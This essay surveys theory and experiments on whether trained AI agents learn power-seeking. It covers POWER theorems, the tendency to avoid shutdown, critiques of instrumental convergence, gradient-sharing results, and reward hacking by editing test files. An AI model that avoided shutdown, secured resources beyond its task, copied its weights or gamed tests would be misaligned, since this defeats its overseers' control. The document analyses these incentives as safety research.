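Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, model an environment as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite set of states by choosing actions. A reward function R gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. The optimal value V*(s) of a state s is the total discounted reward the agent collects from there if it acts as well as possible. A state that has a high optimal value under many reward functions is a good place to wait for someone who doesn't yet know what they will want. The definition of power averages over those functions:

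POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

where E stands for the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent did not control, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a shutdown state has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or settle in one neighboring state has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two. The largest of n such numbers averages n/(n + 1).

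These values depend on which reward functions are averaged. If the only possible goal were to be shut down, the shutdown state would have the most POWER. The theorems therefore compare, for any reward function, how many of the possible ways to shuffle its rewards among the states favor each choice. "Most goals" means most of these shuffles.

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions that lead into separate regions. Each policy produces a list of how often the agent visits each state. The larger region contains a copy of the smaller if swapping the labels of some states turns every list for the smaller region into a list for the larger one. Turner and colleagues prove that at least as many shuffles of a reward function then make it optimal to enter the larger region as the smaller, at any discount rate. The proof uses the same label swap to pair each reward function that favors the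 smaller region with one that favors the larger.

Few environments have such an exact symmetry. The condition is easier to meet when γ equals 1, because then only the states where the agent ends up matter. Shutdown is a single final state, and an agent that stays active can usually reach many others, so most reward functions favor avoiding shutdown. In Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player, most reward functions favor dodging a nearby ghost, even when they are unrelated to the game's score.

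The action that leads to the most POWER may still not be optimal for most goals. POWER is an average, so a few goals with a great deal to gain can raise it, whereas the theorems count every shuffle once. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions.

### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

The agent does not have to be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with retargetability, meaning that changing a parameter of the decision procedure can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In a reduced version of Pac-Man, the player either dies at once, eats a cherry or eats an apple. If these outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, the best choice is to die. Swapping the utility of death with that of either the cherry or the apple makes survival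 the best choice. Each assignment of utilities that leads to death therefore corresponds to two different assignments that lead to survival, so those that lead to survival outnumber those that lead to death by at least two to one. With n such swaps, the ratio is at least n to one.

The result covers procedures that do not resemble planning. One example takes a number from 1 to 6 as its parameter and chooses death only if the number is 1. The theorem does not apply to a procedure that chooses death for every parameter value, because that procedure is not retargetable.

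A trained agent's retargetability depends on its skill. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the early deep learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can redirect it to another room. Go-Explore explores much further, and Turner and Tadepalli argue that this makes it more retargetable. They speculate that training methods in general become more retargetable as they improve.

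The theorem compares many separate training runs, each with its own reward function, while the argument from repeated reinforcement concerns one network that learns many tasks. To connect them, we have to treat the runs as columns of a single table and see what their outputs have in common. Another of Turner and Tadepalli's examples shows why this is hard. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless the first move is down the ladder. Most reward functions over the five possible first moves favor something other than "down". But if the reward depends on later outcomes, such as which room the player ends up in, most reward functions favor "down", because every other move ends the game.

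### A hub that changes sides

In a simple example, an agent reaches a fork. The right branch leads to a hub from which it can reach any of three places, and the left branch leads only to a fourth. Each of the four places is equally often the goal. If a move right counts as +1 and a move left as −1, the average correct move is +0.5, because three of the four goals require going right. With n places behind the hub and one on the left, the average is (n − 1)/(n + 1). A network with a bias term could learn to favor going right before it learned to tell the goals apart.

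Suppose training covers many such environments, and the hub is on the left in half of them. Left and right are then correct equally often for each goal, so the average correct move is zero. Moving toward the hub is still correct for three of the four goals in every environment. But if the network's only inputs are a constant and the name of the goal, neither correlates with the correct move.

The regularity returns if the input includes a feature that is +1 when the right side leaves more places reachable and −1 when the left side does. The following table gives each input feature's entry in the input-output correlation matrix, which is the average product of the feature and the correct move.

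| Input feature | Hub always on the right | Hub on a random side |
|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.5 | 0 |
| The side that leaves more places reachable | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The side that leads to the current goal | 1 | 1 |

The same behavior in the same environments is therefore a mode for one network but not for another, because their representations differ. The representation can also be on the output side. If the network first produced "toward the hub" and a later layer translated this into left or right, a constant input would again be enough. An unreliable feature gives a weaker mode. If the feature identified the hub's side correctly in 80 percent of environments, its entry would fall from 0.5 to 0.3.

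A mode can also be useless for layouts the network was not trained on. If every combination of goal and layout had its own input unit, the network would learn all the moves together as one mode, but it would have no learned output for a new layout, just as the animal network has none for a fifth item.

The last row of the table shows a further difficulty. An agent usually knows its goal, and a feature that indicates which side leads there (the goal feature) predicts the correct move perfectly. A linear network given both features initially puts half as much weight on the hub feature as on the goal feature. By the end of training, it puts no weight on the hub feature, because the goal feature is sufficient. An agent that knows its goal then no longer favors hubs, even though it passed through one to reach most of its goals.

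The result changes if the agent learns its goal only after passing the fork. The goal is then within reach of the hub with probability three in four, compared with one in four for the other side, so the hub is always the better choice and its feature has an entry of 1. Many of an agent's precautions guard against uncertainty in this way. It copies a file because the edit might go wrong, and reserves spare computing time because the experiment might take longer than planned. The power theorems assume an agent with a settled goal, so they may understate how consistently such precautions are rewarded. If the hub's side is random, however, the cosine between raw moves toward it still averages zero.

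### Shared structure within one environment

A network could learn a feature for "leaves more places reachable" by learning how valuable each state is for many goals. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (*Universal Value Function Approximators*, 2015) trained networks to estimate the value of any state for any goal in the same environment. They put the values in a table with a row for each state and a column for each goal, then approximated the table with a few components, much as singular value decomposition does.

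If the agent's goal is equally likely to be any one place, the average of a state's row in this table is that state's POWER, apart from scaling and the treatment of the starting state. Because the entries are never negative, the table's strongest mode can't weight some goals positively and others negatively. The mode is therefore a kind of average over goals, and should rank states roughly by how well they serve goals in general.

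The results for a gridworld with four connected rooms fit this expectation. Schaul and colleagues reconstructed the values from three components. The first appeared to separate the inside of the rooms from the corners, and the other two together appeared to identify the room. As they allowed more components, the resulting policies soon became optimal while the value estimates kept improving, so a few shared patterns were enough to act well on many goals.

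Even so, a pattern in the value table does not by itself produce a pattern in behavior. Moving from a corner into the room requires a different move from each corner, so raw moves cancel out, as they do when a hub changes sides. Moves toward a doorway cancel out too. An agent in one room must pass through the doorway to reach any goal in the next room, which makes the doorway a bottleneck state. Turner and colleagues point to earlier work by Menache and colleagues (2002) on agents that identify such states and navigate toward them. Such an agent needs a representation of "toward the doorway", since no single compass direction leads there from everywhere.

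In gridworlds, the best place to wait, as measured by POWER, also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. For a very short-sighted agent, POWER depends on the number of cells it can reach within one step. In a three-by-three grid where the agent may also stay put, the center has five such options, an edge cell four and a corner three, so their POWER values are about 0.83, 0.80 and 0.75. In a maze, a short-sighted agent has about equal POWER at every junction, but with a discount rate of 0.99, POWER is concentrated in a few cells near the middle of the maze. Short and long tasks can therefore favor different positions in the same environment.

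The differences in POWER between neighboring cells also shrink as the agent looks further ahead. Turner and colleagues prove that if an agent can step back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ. At a discount rate of 0.99, that is 0.01. Shutdown is different because the agent can't step back. In the three-by-three grid, an active agent's POWER approaches 0.9 as γ approaches 1, while a shutdown state's POWER stays at 0.5. Avoiding irreversible losses, such as deleting the only copy of a file, is therefore a firmer basis for a general tendency than seeking good positions.

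Schaul and colleagues also tested how well the shared structure carried over to new goals. In one experiment, a network trained on goals in three of the four rooms scored about 24 percent on goals in the fourth, where 0 percent is random behavior and 100 percent is optimal. In another, a network that had already learned some goals in an environment needed about 1,000 more samples to do well on new ones, compared with about 100,000 for a network that started from scratch. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, a network trained on goals for 29 food pellets gave good estimates for five others.

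All of these goals belonged to one environment. Schaul and colleagues distinguish goals, which change only what the agent is rewarded for, from tasks, which may also change how the environment responds to its actions. They note that the structure they exploit may be missing when the environment's responses differ between tasks. Language model agents fall between these cases, because some of their tasks share an environment and others don't. A file system works the same way whether the agent is fixing a bug or editing a report, and the same copy command preserves the original in both cases. A price negotiation has no copy command, and holding back an offer resembles making a backup only in the general sense that both keep options open.

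*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) suggests that networks might learn that higher level on their own. Acquiring resources or control could be a common pattern in successful policies across many environments, and a network might represent that pattern more simply than many tailored policies. This is a conjecture, and it holds only if the network can represent control simply. A network that starts with only pixels or commands would have to build a feature for control, whereas a pretrained language model may already have one.

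### Choices that power does not rank

Even a perfect feature for "more options" is useful only if one choice clearly leaves more of them. Tarsney (2025) argues in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that often no choice clearly does. He represents a situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in one of several outcomes. Each strategy gives a probability for every outcome, called a lottery, and an agent's power is the set of lotteries it can choose from. He then considers an agent with randomly generated goals, assuming very little about the random process except that it favors no outcome in advance.

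If one branch offers every lottery that another does and some more, the agent is more likely to take it. If the branch extends the set in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly take it, even at a small risk. Surviving usually adds lotteries without removing any, because an agent that survives can still do nothing. But most real choices require giving something up, so one branch's set of lotteries rarely contains the other's.

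Turner and colleagues compare sets by size after relabeling the outcomes, which covers more cases but gives weaker conclusions. In Tarsney's example, going up gives three outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and another with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the labels of the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so the lower branch has strictly more options. Yet the agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second and down if it prefers the second to the first, and the two preferences are equally likely. The extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely because it benefits only agents that would have gone down anyway.

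Tarsney then proves that no ranking of all situations by power can predict which one such an agent will tend to choose. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes and the agent chooses between two branches. In the first, it can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. An easily pleased agent that dislikes only one outcome is certain to avoid it in the first branch but has only an 11/12 chance of avoiding it in the second. A hard-to-please agent that likes only one outcome has a 1/9 chance of getting it in the first branch and a 1/4 chance in the second. Which branch gives the agent more power therefore depends on how easy it is to please.

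Training includes tasks of both types. An agent that maintains a database will usually do fine and mainly needs to prevent a few disasters. An agent looking for a difficult proof will usually fail and needs to improve its odds of a rare success. If maintenance rewards keeping a reserve while proof search rewards spending the whole budget on the best attempt, their effects on the general mode partly cancel.

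The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximizes expected utility would prefer any other situation, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining such power than about agents with many competitors, for whom seeking power is risky and closes off other things they might value. Ordinary training tasks offer nothing close to absolute power, so the strongest theoretical case for different goals favoring the same action concerns situations that rarely appear in the training data.

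### Which goals count?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, raises the more basic objection that the theorems do not support the conclusions people draw from them. The argument for catastrophic risk requires that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity, not just that power is useful for many goals. Thorstad notes that money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. In his view, Turner and colleagues mainly argue that agents would avoid shutdown, which falls well short of showing that they would seek control over people.

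The argument from repeated reinforcement can still hold despite this part of the objection, because a network could form a strong habit of securing resources without pursuing them to a catastrophic degree. But Thorstad's two other points also apply to the habit.

One objection concerns how to count options. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that an agent can move between but never leave, where it does something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything else, and the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favor going there. Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make agents safe by building a Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all those states as roughly the same, but then the number of states no longer determines what the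 agent will do. For a network in training, the second reply seems right, because different ways of counting sheep add nothing to the correlation matrix if no task rewards the differences between them.

Thorstad also argues that we can learn little about the agent developers build from facts about shuffled goals. If a person would rather help an old woman cross the street than rob her, that preference is not luck, even though swapping the values they place on the two actions would make them a robber. Training shapes an agent's goals, so the shuffles are not equally likely.

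In the hub example, the average of +0.5 assumed that all four goals were equally common. If the fourth place were the goal in three quarters of the training tasks, and the other three goals split the rest equally, the average would be −0.5 and the network would learn to lean away from the hub. The theorems count possible goals, whereas the correlation matrix weights tasks by how often they occur in training. One reply is that developers choose tasks for their usefulness, and very few useful tasks go better after the agent has been shut down or lost its only copy of the data. That is plausible for survival and backups, but much less so for acquiring more than a task requires.

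The size of the benefit matters too. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to derive the direction of an agent's incentives from premises about persistence, without counting goals. But it accepts the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's criticism that random desires produce only biases toward certain choices, and it concedes that "direction without magnitude yields an incentive, not a prediction". A singular value also depends on the size of the matrix's entries as well as their sign.

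*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) partly answers the objection about shuffled goals. It considers only the goals, or reward functions, for which an agent's behavior in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level could have learned to reach either the coin or the end. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

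Krakovna and Kramar then put the trained agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either shut down or continue. The rewards of the states ahead played no part in training, so swapping them yields another goal that fits the training equally well. Suppose the agent gives enough weight to the future and could return repeatedly to any of n of these states by continuing. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the n states turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors continuing. In each set of goals that differ only in how these rewards are arranged, at least n/(n + 1) therefore favor avoiding shutdown, or 90 percent if n is 9.

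The proof relies on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar state. The agent must learn a goal, all rewards must be zero or positive, and no state from training may be reachable from the new state. The assumption about rewards favors survival, because an agent penalized at every step may do better by stopping. Most importantly, they assume that training is equally likely to produce any goal compatible with it.

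Equal probability is a poor description of how networks generalize. It treats the reward of each new state as independent of what the agent has learned, but a network's estimate of that reward depends on how closely the state resembles familiar ones. The probability that the agent avoids shutdown could be higher than n/(n + 1) if training often rewarded staying active and the new state looks similar, or much lower if training often rewarded finishing the job and stopping when told to.

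## Does reinforcement learning strengthen a behavior because many tasks reward it?

Deep linear networks learn from correct outputs, but an agent's developers seldom have a correct output for every step of a long task, so they rely heavily on reinforcement learning instead. The model attempts a task several times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and gradient descent makes the better attempts more likely. Reward for a behavior in one task can change the same behavior in another, but only through weights that both tasks use. An exact formula for this effect shows that tasks can weaken a shared behavior as well as strengthen it.

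### How one task's update reaches another

Let π(y|x) be the probability that a model gives response y to prompt x, the text that sets the task, and let r(x, y) be the reward for that response. Suppose training takes very small steps in the direction that raises the average reward over N prompts. The logarithm of a response's probability then drifts at the rate

d/dt log π(y|x) = (1/N) Σₓ′ Cov[r(x′, y′), K((x, y), (x′, y′))]

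The sum runs over all prompts x′, and the covariance at each prompt runs over the model's possible responses y′. K measures gradient alignment. It is the dot product of the weight changes that would make y more likely at x and those that would make y′ more likely at x′. If K is positive, making y′ more likely at x′ also makes y more likely at x. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) derived a version of this formula for language models, and *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) used it to work out when training on many prompts strengthens a response.

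One term in the sum comes from the prompt x itself and exists in any model. The other terms come from other prompts and depend on shared weights. If every prompt had its own weights, K would be zero between prompts, and training on one task would not affect the others, even if a thousand tasks rewarded the same behavior.

The covariance adds a second condition, because it is zero at any prompt where all attempts earn the same reward, however high. Training responds only to an attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. If an agent already copies the file in every attempt, further success does not reinforce the copying.

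### A wrong answer accepted on one prompt or on 64

Li and colleagues tested the effect of sharing in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. Each of the 64 prompts asks for the product of two digits from 2 to 9, and a response is any two-digit string from 00 to 99. The model is a two-layer transformer with 101,706 parameters. A verifier, the program that checks answers, accepts the right answer to each prompt and also one wrong answer.

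In one condition, each prompt has a different accepted wrong answer. In the others, groups of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or all 64 prompts share one. Universality, the fraction of prompts on which the verifier accepts the same wrong answer, therefore ranges from 1/64 to 1. The verifier's false-positive rate is one wrong answer in 99 in every condition.

Before reinforcement learning, the experimenters trained the model on examples until it was right 44 percent of the time. Some examples demonstrated wrong answers that would later be rewarded, so the share of rewarded answers that were wrong, averaged over prompts, started at about 0.128. In theory, if training maximized reward with a penalty for departing from the starting model, it would multiply the probability of every rewarded answer to a prompt by the same factor, and this share would not change. Any change therefore comes from the way training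 moves the weights.

After 400 training steps, the share had fallen to 0.025 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt and risen to 0.160 when the same wrong answer worked on all 64. The model's true accuracy was 97 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. These figures are averages over ten runs with different random starting weights and choices of wrong answers. Assigning prompts to groups at random gave a similar pattern.

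The experimenters gave each prompt its own copy of the same transformer to check that shared weights were responsible. The share then rose by only 0.002 for each doubling of universality, compared with 0.021 in the shared model, and the 0.002 rise is within the range of chance. Even when the same wrong answer worked everywhere, the share in the separate copies ended 0.090 below where it started, and the copies answered correctly 96 percent of the time.

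The copies probably suppressed the wrong answer because of a process within each prompt. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, shows that the update to an action depends on its advantage multiplied by its probability. When two actions are equally rewarded, the one that starts out more likely therefore gets larger updates and becomes increasingly favored. In the multiplication task, the right answer usually starts out more likely than the accepted wrong one.

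The results varied widely around the average of 0.160. Nine of the ten seeds ended between 0.02 and 0.22, and the tenth ended at 0.56. Half of the runs suppressed the universal wrong answer, and without the run that ended at 0.56, the average would be about 0.114, below the starting share. At this learning rate (the size of each training step), universality weakened the suppression but did not reliably amplify the answer.

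Larger steps changed that. The table below gives the average change in the share of rewarded answers that were wrong. GRPO, a common method, compares several sampled attempts at the same prompt.

| Method and learning rate | Wrong answer accepted on 1 prompt | Wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 0.0003 | −0.103 | −0.051 |
| Adam, 0.001 (main result) | −0.102 | +0.028 |
| Adam, 0.003 | −0.098 | +0.600 |
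| Adam, 0.01 | +0.210 | +0.869 |
| GRPO, 0.001 | −0.098 | +0.623 |
| Plain gradient descent, 0.3 | −0.077 | +0.867 |

The right-hand figure is higher in every row. Li and colleagues tried 11 settings, and all showed a clear upward slope except the largest learning rate for plain gradient descent, where training broke down. But whether training amplifies or suppresses an answer depends on the learning rate. Their main result uses the smallest learning rate that brought the verifier's reward within 0.001 of the best. With Adam at three times that rate, all ten seeds amplified the universal answer and suppressed the one-prompt answer. At ten times, even the one-prompt answers became more likely, and accuracy in that condition fell to 28 percent.

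According to the argument from repeated reinforcement, a behavior gets stronger as more tasks reward it, but in these results the effect depended on the fraction of tasks that rewarded it. When the experimenters used only 16 prompts, a wrong answer accepted on all 16 changed the share by −0.024. With 64 prompts, one accepted on all 64 changed it by +0.021, which is about the same given the variation between seeds, while one accepted on only 16 changed it by −0.081. If a developer doubles both the number of tasks that reward a behavior and the number that don't, the shared push should not get stronger.

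The practical effect can be large. In another experiment, the verifier accepted both a universal wrong answer and a separate one for each prompt, and the experimenters removed one kind or the other, eliminating 64 errors either way. At the main learning rate, removing the universal answer left the model 8 percentage points more accurate than removing the separate ones, but most of that gap also appeared without shared weights. At three times that learning rate, the gap was 38 points, and shared weights accounted for roughly 32 of them.

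### Why the pass rate sets a threshold

The fraction of prompts that reward a response matters because the other prompts train the model against it. When the model gives the response to a prompt that doesn't reward it, the response scores below that prompt's average and training makes it less likely. Because the model uses the same weights for every prompt, the response also becomes less likely on other prompts, including those that would have rewarded it.

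The pass rate V is the fraction of the model's attempts that currently earn reward. A prompt that rewards a response makes it more likely, with a push proportional to 1 − V, and a prompt that doesn't reward it makes it less likely, with a push proportional to V. Suppose V is 0.5, the model is equally likely to give the response on every prompt, and all gradients align equally. If 24 of 64 prompts reward the response, the net push is 24 × 0.5 − 40 × 0.5 = −8, so the response becomes less likely. If 40 reward it, the net push is +8. But once V reaches 0.8, the net push with those 40 prompts is 40 × 0.2 − 24 × 0.8 = −11.2, so the response becomes less likely even though most prompts reward it.

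Training therefore makes a shared response more likely when the fraction of prompts that accept it exceeds the model's pass rate. This threshold rises as the model improves, so training can strengthen a response early and suppress it later. When the model is highly competent, training on net strengthens only a shared response that almost all prompts accept.

Prompts generally don't have equal weight. A prompt's weight is its gradient alignment multiplied by the probability that the model gives the response to that prompt. In the main experiment, the initial training had concentrated each wrong answer's probability on the prompts that would later accept it. When a quarter of prompts accepted an answer, 68 percent of its total probability was already on those prompts, so the other prompts had only a weak effect on it.

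Li and colleagues then repeated the experiment, always starting from the same model, which gave one wrong answer at similar rates on every prompt. They changed only which prompts accepted that answer. At all six levels of universality below 1, the shared model suppressed the answer more than a model with separate parameters did, even when half of the prompts accepted it. When every prompt accepted it, the larger learning rate again strongly amplified it.

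Suppose two agents face the same tasks, and one secures resources mainly where doing so is rewarded, while the other does so indiscriminately. Training is more likely to strengthen the first agent's general tendency to secure resources, because the second agent is also penalized for securing them on some tasks.

The threshold describes only one of the influences between prompts, and its derivation assumes the same pass rate on every prompt. In experiments, its prediction matched the direction of the exact influence from other prompts for 93 percent of averages over prompts and 70 percent of individual prompts. The influences it leaves out were about as large as the one it describes. The threshold is useful for predicting the direction in which tasks influence each other, but it predicts the outcome of training poorly.

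### The same action or the same computation

Whether two prompts' gradients align depends on how the model arrives at its responses. The multiplication model largely works out each product separately, even when two products have the same answer, as 2 × 6 and 3 × 4 do. The average cosine between the gradients for different prompts' correct answers was only 0.03. For the accepted wrong answers, the average was 0.02 when each prompt had its own wrong answer and 0.29 when all prompts shared one. The model could produce the shared wrong answer in much the same way for every question, which is why Li and colleagues call alignment a property of "how a response is computed".

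Option-preserving actions as different as copying a file and requesting a budget could reinforce each other if one internal signal produces both. But the same copy command could appear in two tasks for unrelated reasons, serving as a precaution in one and as the requested work in the other. Rewarding it in one task would then do little to strengthen it in the other.

Wording still has some direct influence. Tomihari splits K into two parts. The first depends only on how similar the model's final internal features are in two contexts. If these features have non-negative dot products, then for this part alone, rewarding a token in one context raises that token more than any other in all other contexts. Tomihari found substantial overlap between features, with average cosines of 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. The second part depends on how the weights produce the features, and can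 distinguish between contexts in much finer detail. Precautions that share a phrase or command can therefore reinforce each other in a way that precautions sharing only a purpose cannot.

Measurements of whole weight updates suggest that reinforcement learning updates for broadly different kinds of task overlap only slightly. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model separately on mathematics, science, logic and programming. With reinforcement learning, the cosine between the weight changes for different tasks averaged about 0.00001. With supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, the cosines mostly had magnitudes between 0.1 and 1, and some were negative.

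They explain this by noting that GRPO's advantages sum to zero over the attempts at a prompt, so the average gradient of those attempts cancels and only the differences between them remain. A skilled agent writes fluently and formats its commands correctly in every attempt, so the cancellation removes many such regularities that would otherwise compete with a habit of securing resources. It also removes the habit itself when every attempt at a prompt shows it.

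A cosine of 0.00001 makes a dominant shared component unlikely. If two updates of equal length shared one component and were otherwise at right angles, that component would make up about 0.3 percent of each update's length. But small overlaps can still matter. In the same experiments, reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised the science score by 7.6 percentage points, and training on one task improved the other three by an average of 2.3 points.

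Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, found a similar combination across six kinds of reasoning task. The cosines between gradients were all small, yet training on tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 from training on mathematics. Using the cosines to help choose which kind of task to train on next raised average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a method that considered only how much the model was currently learning from each kind. Even when gradients are only weakly aligned, then, their cosines help predict which tasks will benefit each other.

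Neither group measured the gradient for a particular behavior such as making a backup. That gradient could align closely across tasks even if the rest of the updates did not. These results make it unlikely that reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming mostly strengthens a single shared behavior, but they don't rule out a small common habit that grows during training.

### From wrong answers to precautions

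The multiplication task isolates the effect of shared weights but leaves out nearly all the defining features of a precaution. Each response is two digits, so a shared error is an identical string, whereas securing a file and securing a budget would at most be similar ways of acting. The experimenters also trained the wrong answers into the model at the start, so it did not have to discover them. A precaution comes early in a long task and affects reward only by changing the chance of later success.

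The last difference also changes the arithmetic of the threshold. A rejected answer always scores zero, but an unnecessary backup rarely ruins a task. Suppose an agent takes a precaution in a fraction q of its attempts at some task, and those attempts earn Δ more on average than the others. The covariance between reward and taking the precaution is then

q(1 − q)Δ

A backup that doesn't affect the outcome has a Δ of zero, so it neither strengthens nor weakens the shared tendency. Tasks where a precaution makes no difference therefore don't weaken it the way rejecting prompts weaken a wrong answer.

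Tasks in which a behavior lowers success weaken the shared tendency toward it. Take 100 tasks in which the agent is equally likely to take a precaution and the gradients align equally. Suppose the precaution raises success by 10 percentage points in 20 tasks and, because it takes time, lowers it by 1 point in the other 80. The total is 20 × 10 − 80 × 1 = +120, so training strengthens the shared tendency even in the tasks where the precaution does slight harm. If the precaution instead lowers success by 3 points in those 80 tasks, the total is 200 − 240 = −40, and training weakens the tendency even in the 20 tasks where the precaution helps. The agent can still learn to take the precaution in those 20 tasks, but only through features particular to them.

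Li and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of language models may disagree about reward hacking, which is earning reward without doing the intended task, because the shortcuts they examined worked in different fractions of tasks. In Zhang's study, the flaws in the test suites were specific to each programming problem, and reinforcement learning left the resulting hacks about as common as before. In Khalifa and colleagues' study, the model could edit the test file, which worked on every task, and reinforcement learning amplified this hack. No one has estimated the weighted fraction in either case, so this explanation is a hypothesis. Still, editing the test file resembles a resource-securing action more than a wrong product does, because it gives the agent control over something many tasks depend on.

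### A general pattern in competition with local skill

A general habit of securing things also competes with the particular steps that each task calls for. *Physics of RL* (Meinke, 2026) presents a toy model of this competition. The paper is mainly about reward-seeking, in which a model habitually reasons about how its work will be graded and acts accordingly. Meinke notes that much of the discussion would apply equally to other patterns that help in enough of training, including power-seeking as a means to an end.

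The model has three quantities in each environment, meaning each kind of task with its own reward. The general propensity, p, is the probability that an attempt uses the general pattern. The general skill, g, is the average reward of the attempts that do. The local skill, l, is the average reward of the attempts that don't. The expected reward is then

R = pg + (1 − p)l

If z stands for the log-odds of p, gradient ascent on R gives

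dz/dt = p(1 − p)(g − l)

The model's propensity p to use the general pattern rises only while that pattern earns more reward than the local approach. Each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it, so when p is small, nearly all the practice goes to the local skill. Both skills can eventually become perfect, and then they earn equal reward and p stops rising. The general pattern therefore has to become common before the local skill earns as much reward.

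In a single environment, the general pattern can get ahead of the local skill in two ways. It may start with a higher reward while the local skill improves slowly. Or the two may start level, but the general pattern learns so quickly that it moves ahead even with little practice. Meinke calls the first a skill gap and the second a learnability gap.

With several environments, each quantity also has its own degree of transfer. Using the general pattern more often in one environment can raise its propensity in another, and the same goes for improvement in either skill. If all environments are alike and the effects simply add up, N environments multiply a quantity's learning speed by

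1 + (N − 1)c

where c is the transfer for that quantity. Suppose c is the same for all three. Everything then speeds up by the same factor, and the competition ends as it would have in a single environment, only sooner. Additional environments change the outcome only if some quantities transfer better than others.

### How many environments are enough?

Meinke's central example assumes that the general pattern starts with an advantage and transfers well between environments, while local skills barely transfer. Adding environments then makes the general pattern develop faster without helping the local skills. Above a threshold number of environments, which Meinke calls the critical diversity, the general pattern dominates by the end of training.

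The critical number grows as the initial propensity p₀ shrinks. A simplified calculation shows why. While p is small, it grows at a rate of about

dp/dt = Kp²(g − l)

where K is the speed-up factor for the propensity. One factor of p appears because the model must try the pattern before reward can favor it. The other appears because a given change in log-odds hardly moves a probability that is close to zero. It follows that 1/p falls at a rate of K(g − l). If G is the general pattern's lead over the local skill, added up over the time until the local skill catches up, the pattern becomes common only if KG is greater than about 1/p₀.

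Suppose G is 10 in the model's units of time and c is 0.1. The approximate number of environments needed is then:

| Initial propensity | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |

In this approximation, a pattern that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments. Meinke's fuller simulations show a similar relationship. The critical number plotted against the initial propensity is nearly a straight line on log-log axes.

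Reward can reinforce only what the model already tries, so the starting point matters far more here than in a deep linear network, where learning time depends only on the logarithm of a mode's initial strength. A language model that already considers making backups in one attempt out of ten could learn to do so generally after training on relatively few environments. A model that almost never considers copying its own weights would need much more varied training to learn this as a general behavior, or would learn to do it only in particular environments.

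Meinke also ran simulations in which the environments differed. Each environment was a point in an abstract space, transfer between environments declined with distance, and initial skills and learning speeds varied at random. The general pattern still became more common as the number of environments grew to as many as 10,000, as long as it helped on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills.

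Adding environments helps the general pattern in Meinke's model, but the number of prompts made little difference in the multiplication experiment, because the two models hold different things fixed. Meinke's environments all favor the general pattern on average, which is like having every prompt accept the universal wrong answer, so adding environments makes the pattern grow faster relative to a local competitor. In the multiplication task, changing the number of prompts didn't change the fraction that rejected the universal answer, and rejection was the main thing holding that answer back.

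Meinke describes several of the toy model's assumptions as unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into one of two types and treating the two skills as unrelated. Testing the model would require training language models with a deliberate skill gap and measuring how the propensity and each skill transfer. The assumption about transfer most needs this test because it produces the main result. Reasoning skills that look local can transfer widely, as the gain from tables to simulation shows. Checking results and recovering from errors probably transfer even more widely. An agent with these skills loses less when it lacks a reserve, so the general habit's advantage shrinks in new environments as well as old ones.

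### Cost, context and breadth

A commenter on Meinke's post wanted the model to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If one general pattern performs as well as many local skills, a network can get the same reward more easily by learning the general pattern, and should end up with it however rare it was at first. But if the pattern works only in combination with local skill in every environment, the network would do better to develop the local skill further.

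Securing resources seems to fall between these cases. The thought "get more than I need, in case something goes wrong" applies to almost any task, and a pretrained model may need no further training to learn it. Acting on it requires knowing how to reserve time on a particular machine or whom to ask for money. Once an agent has learned those procedures for each task, the general thought may add little. It would be most useful in unfamiliar tasks, where the agent can work out the procedure but has no habit that prompts it to look for one.

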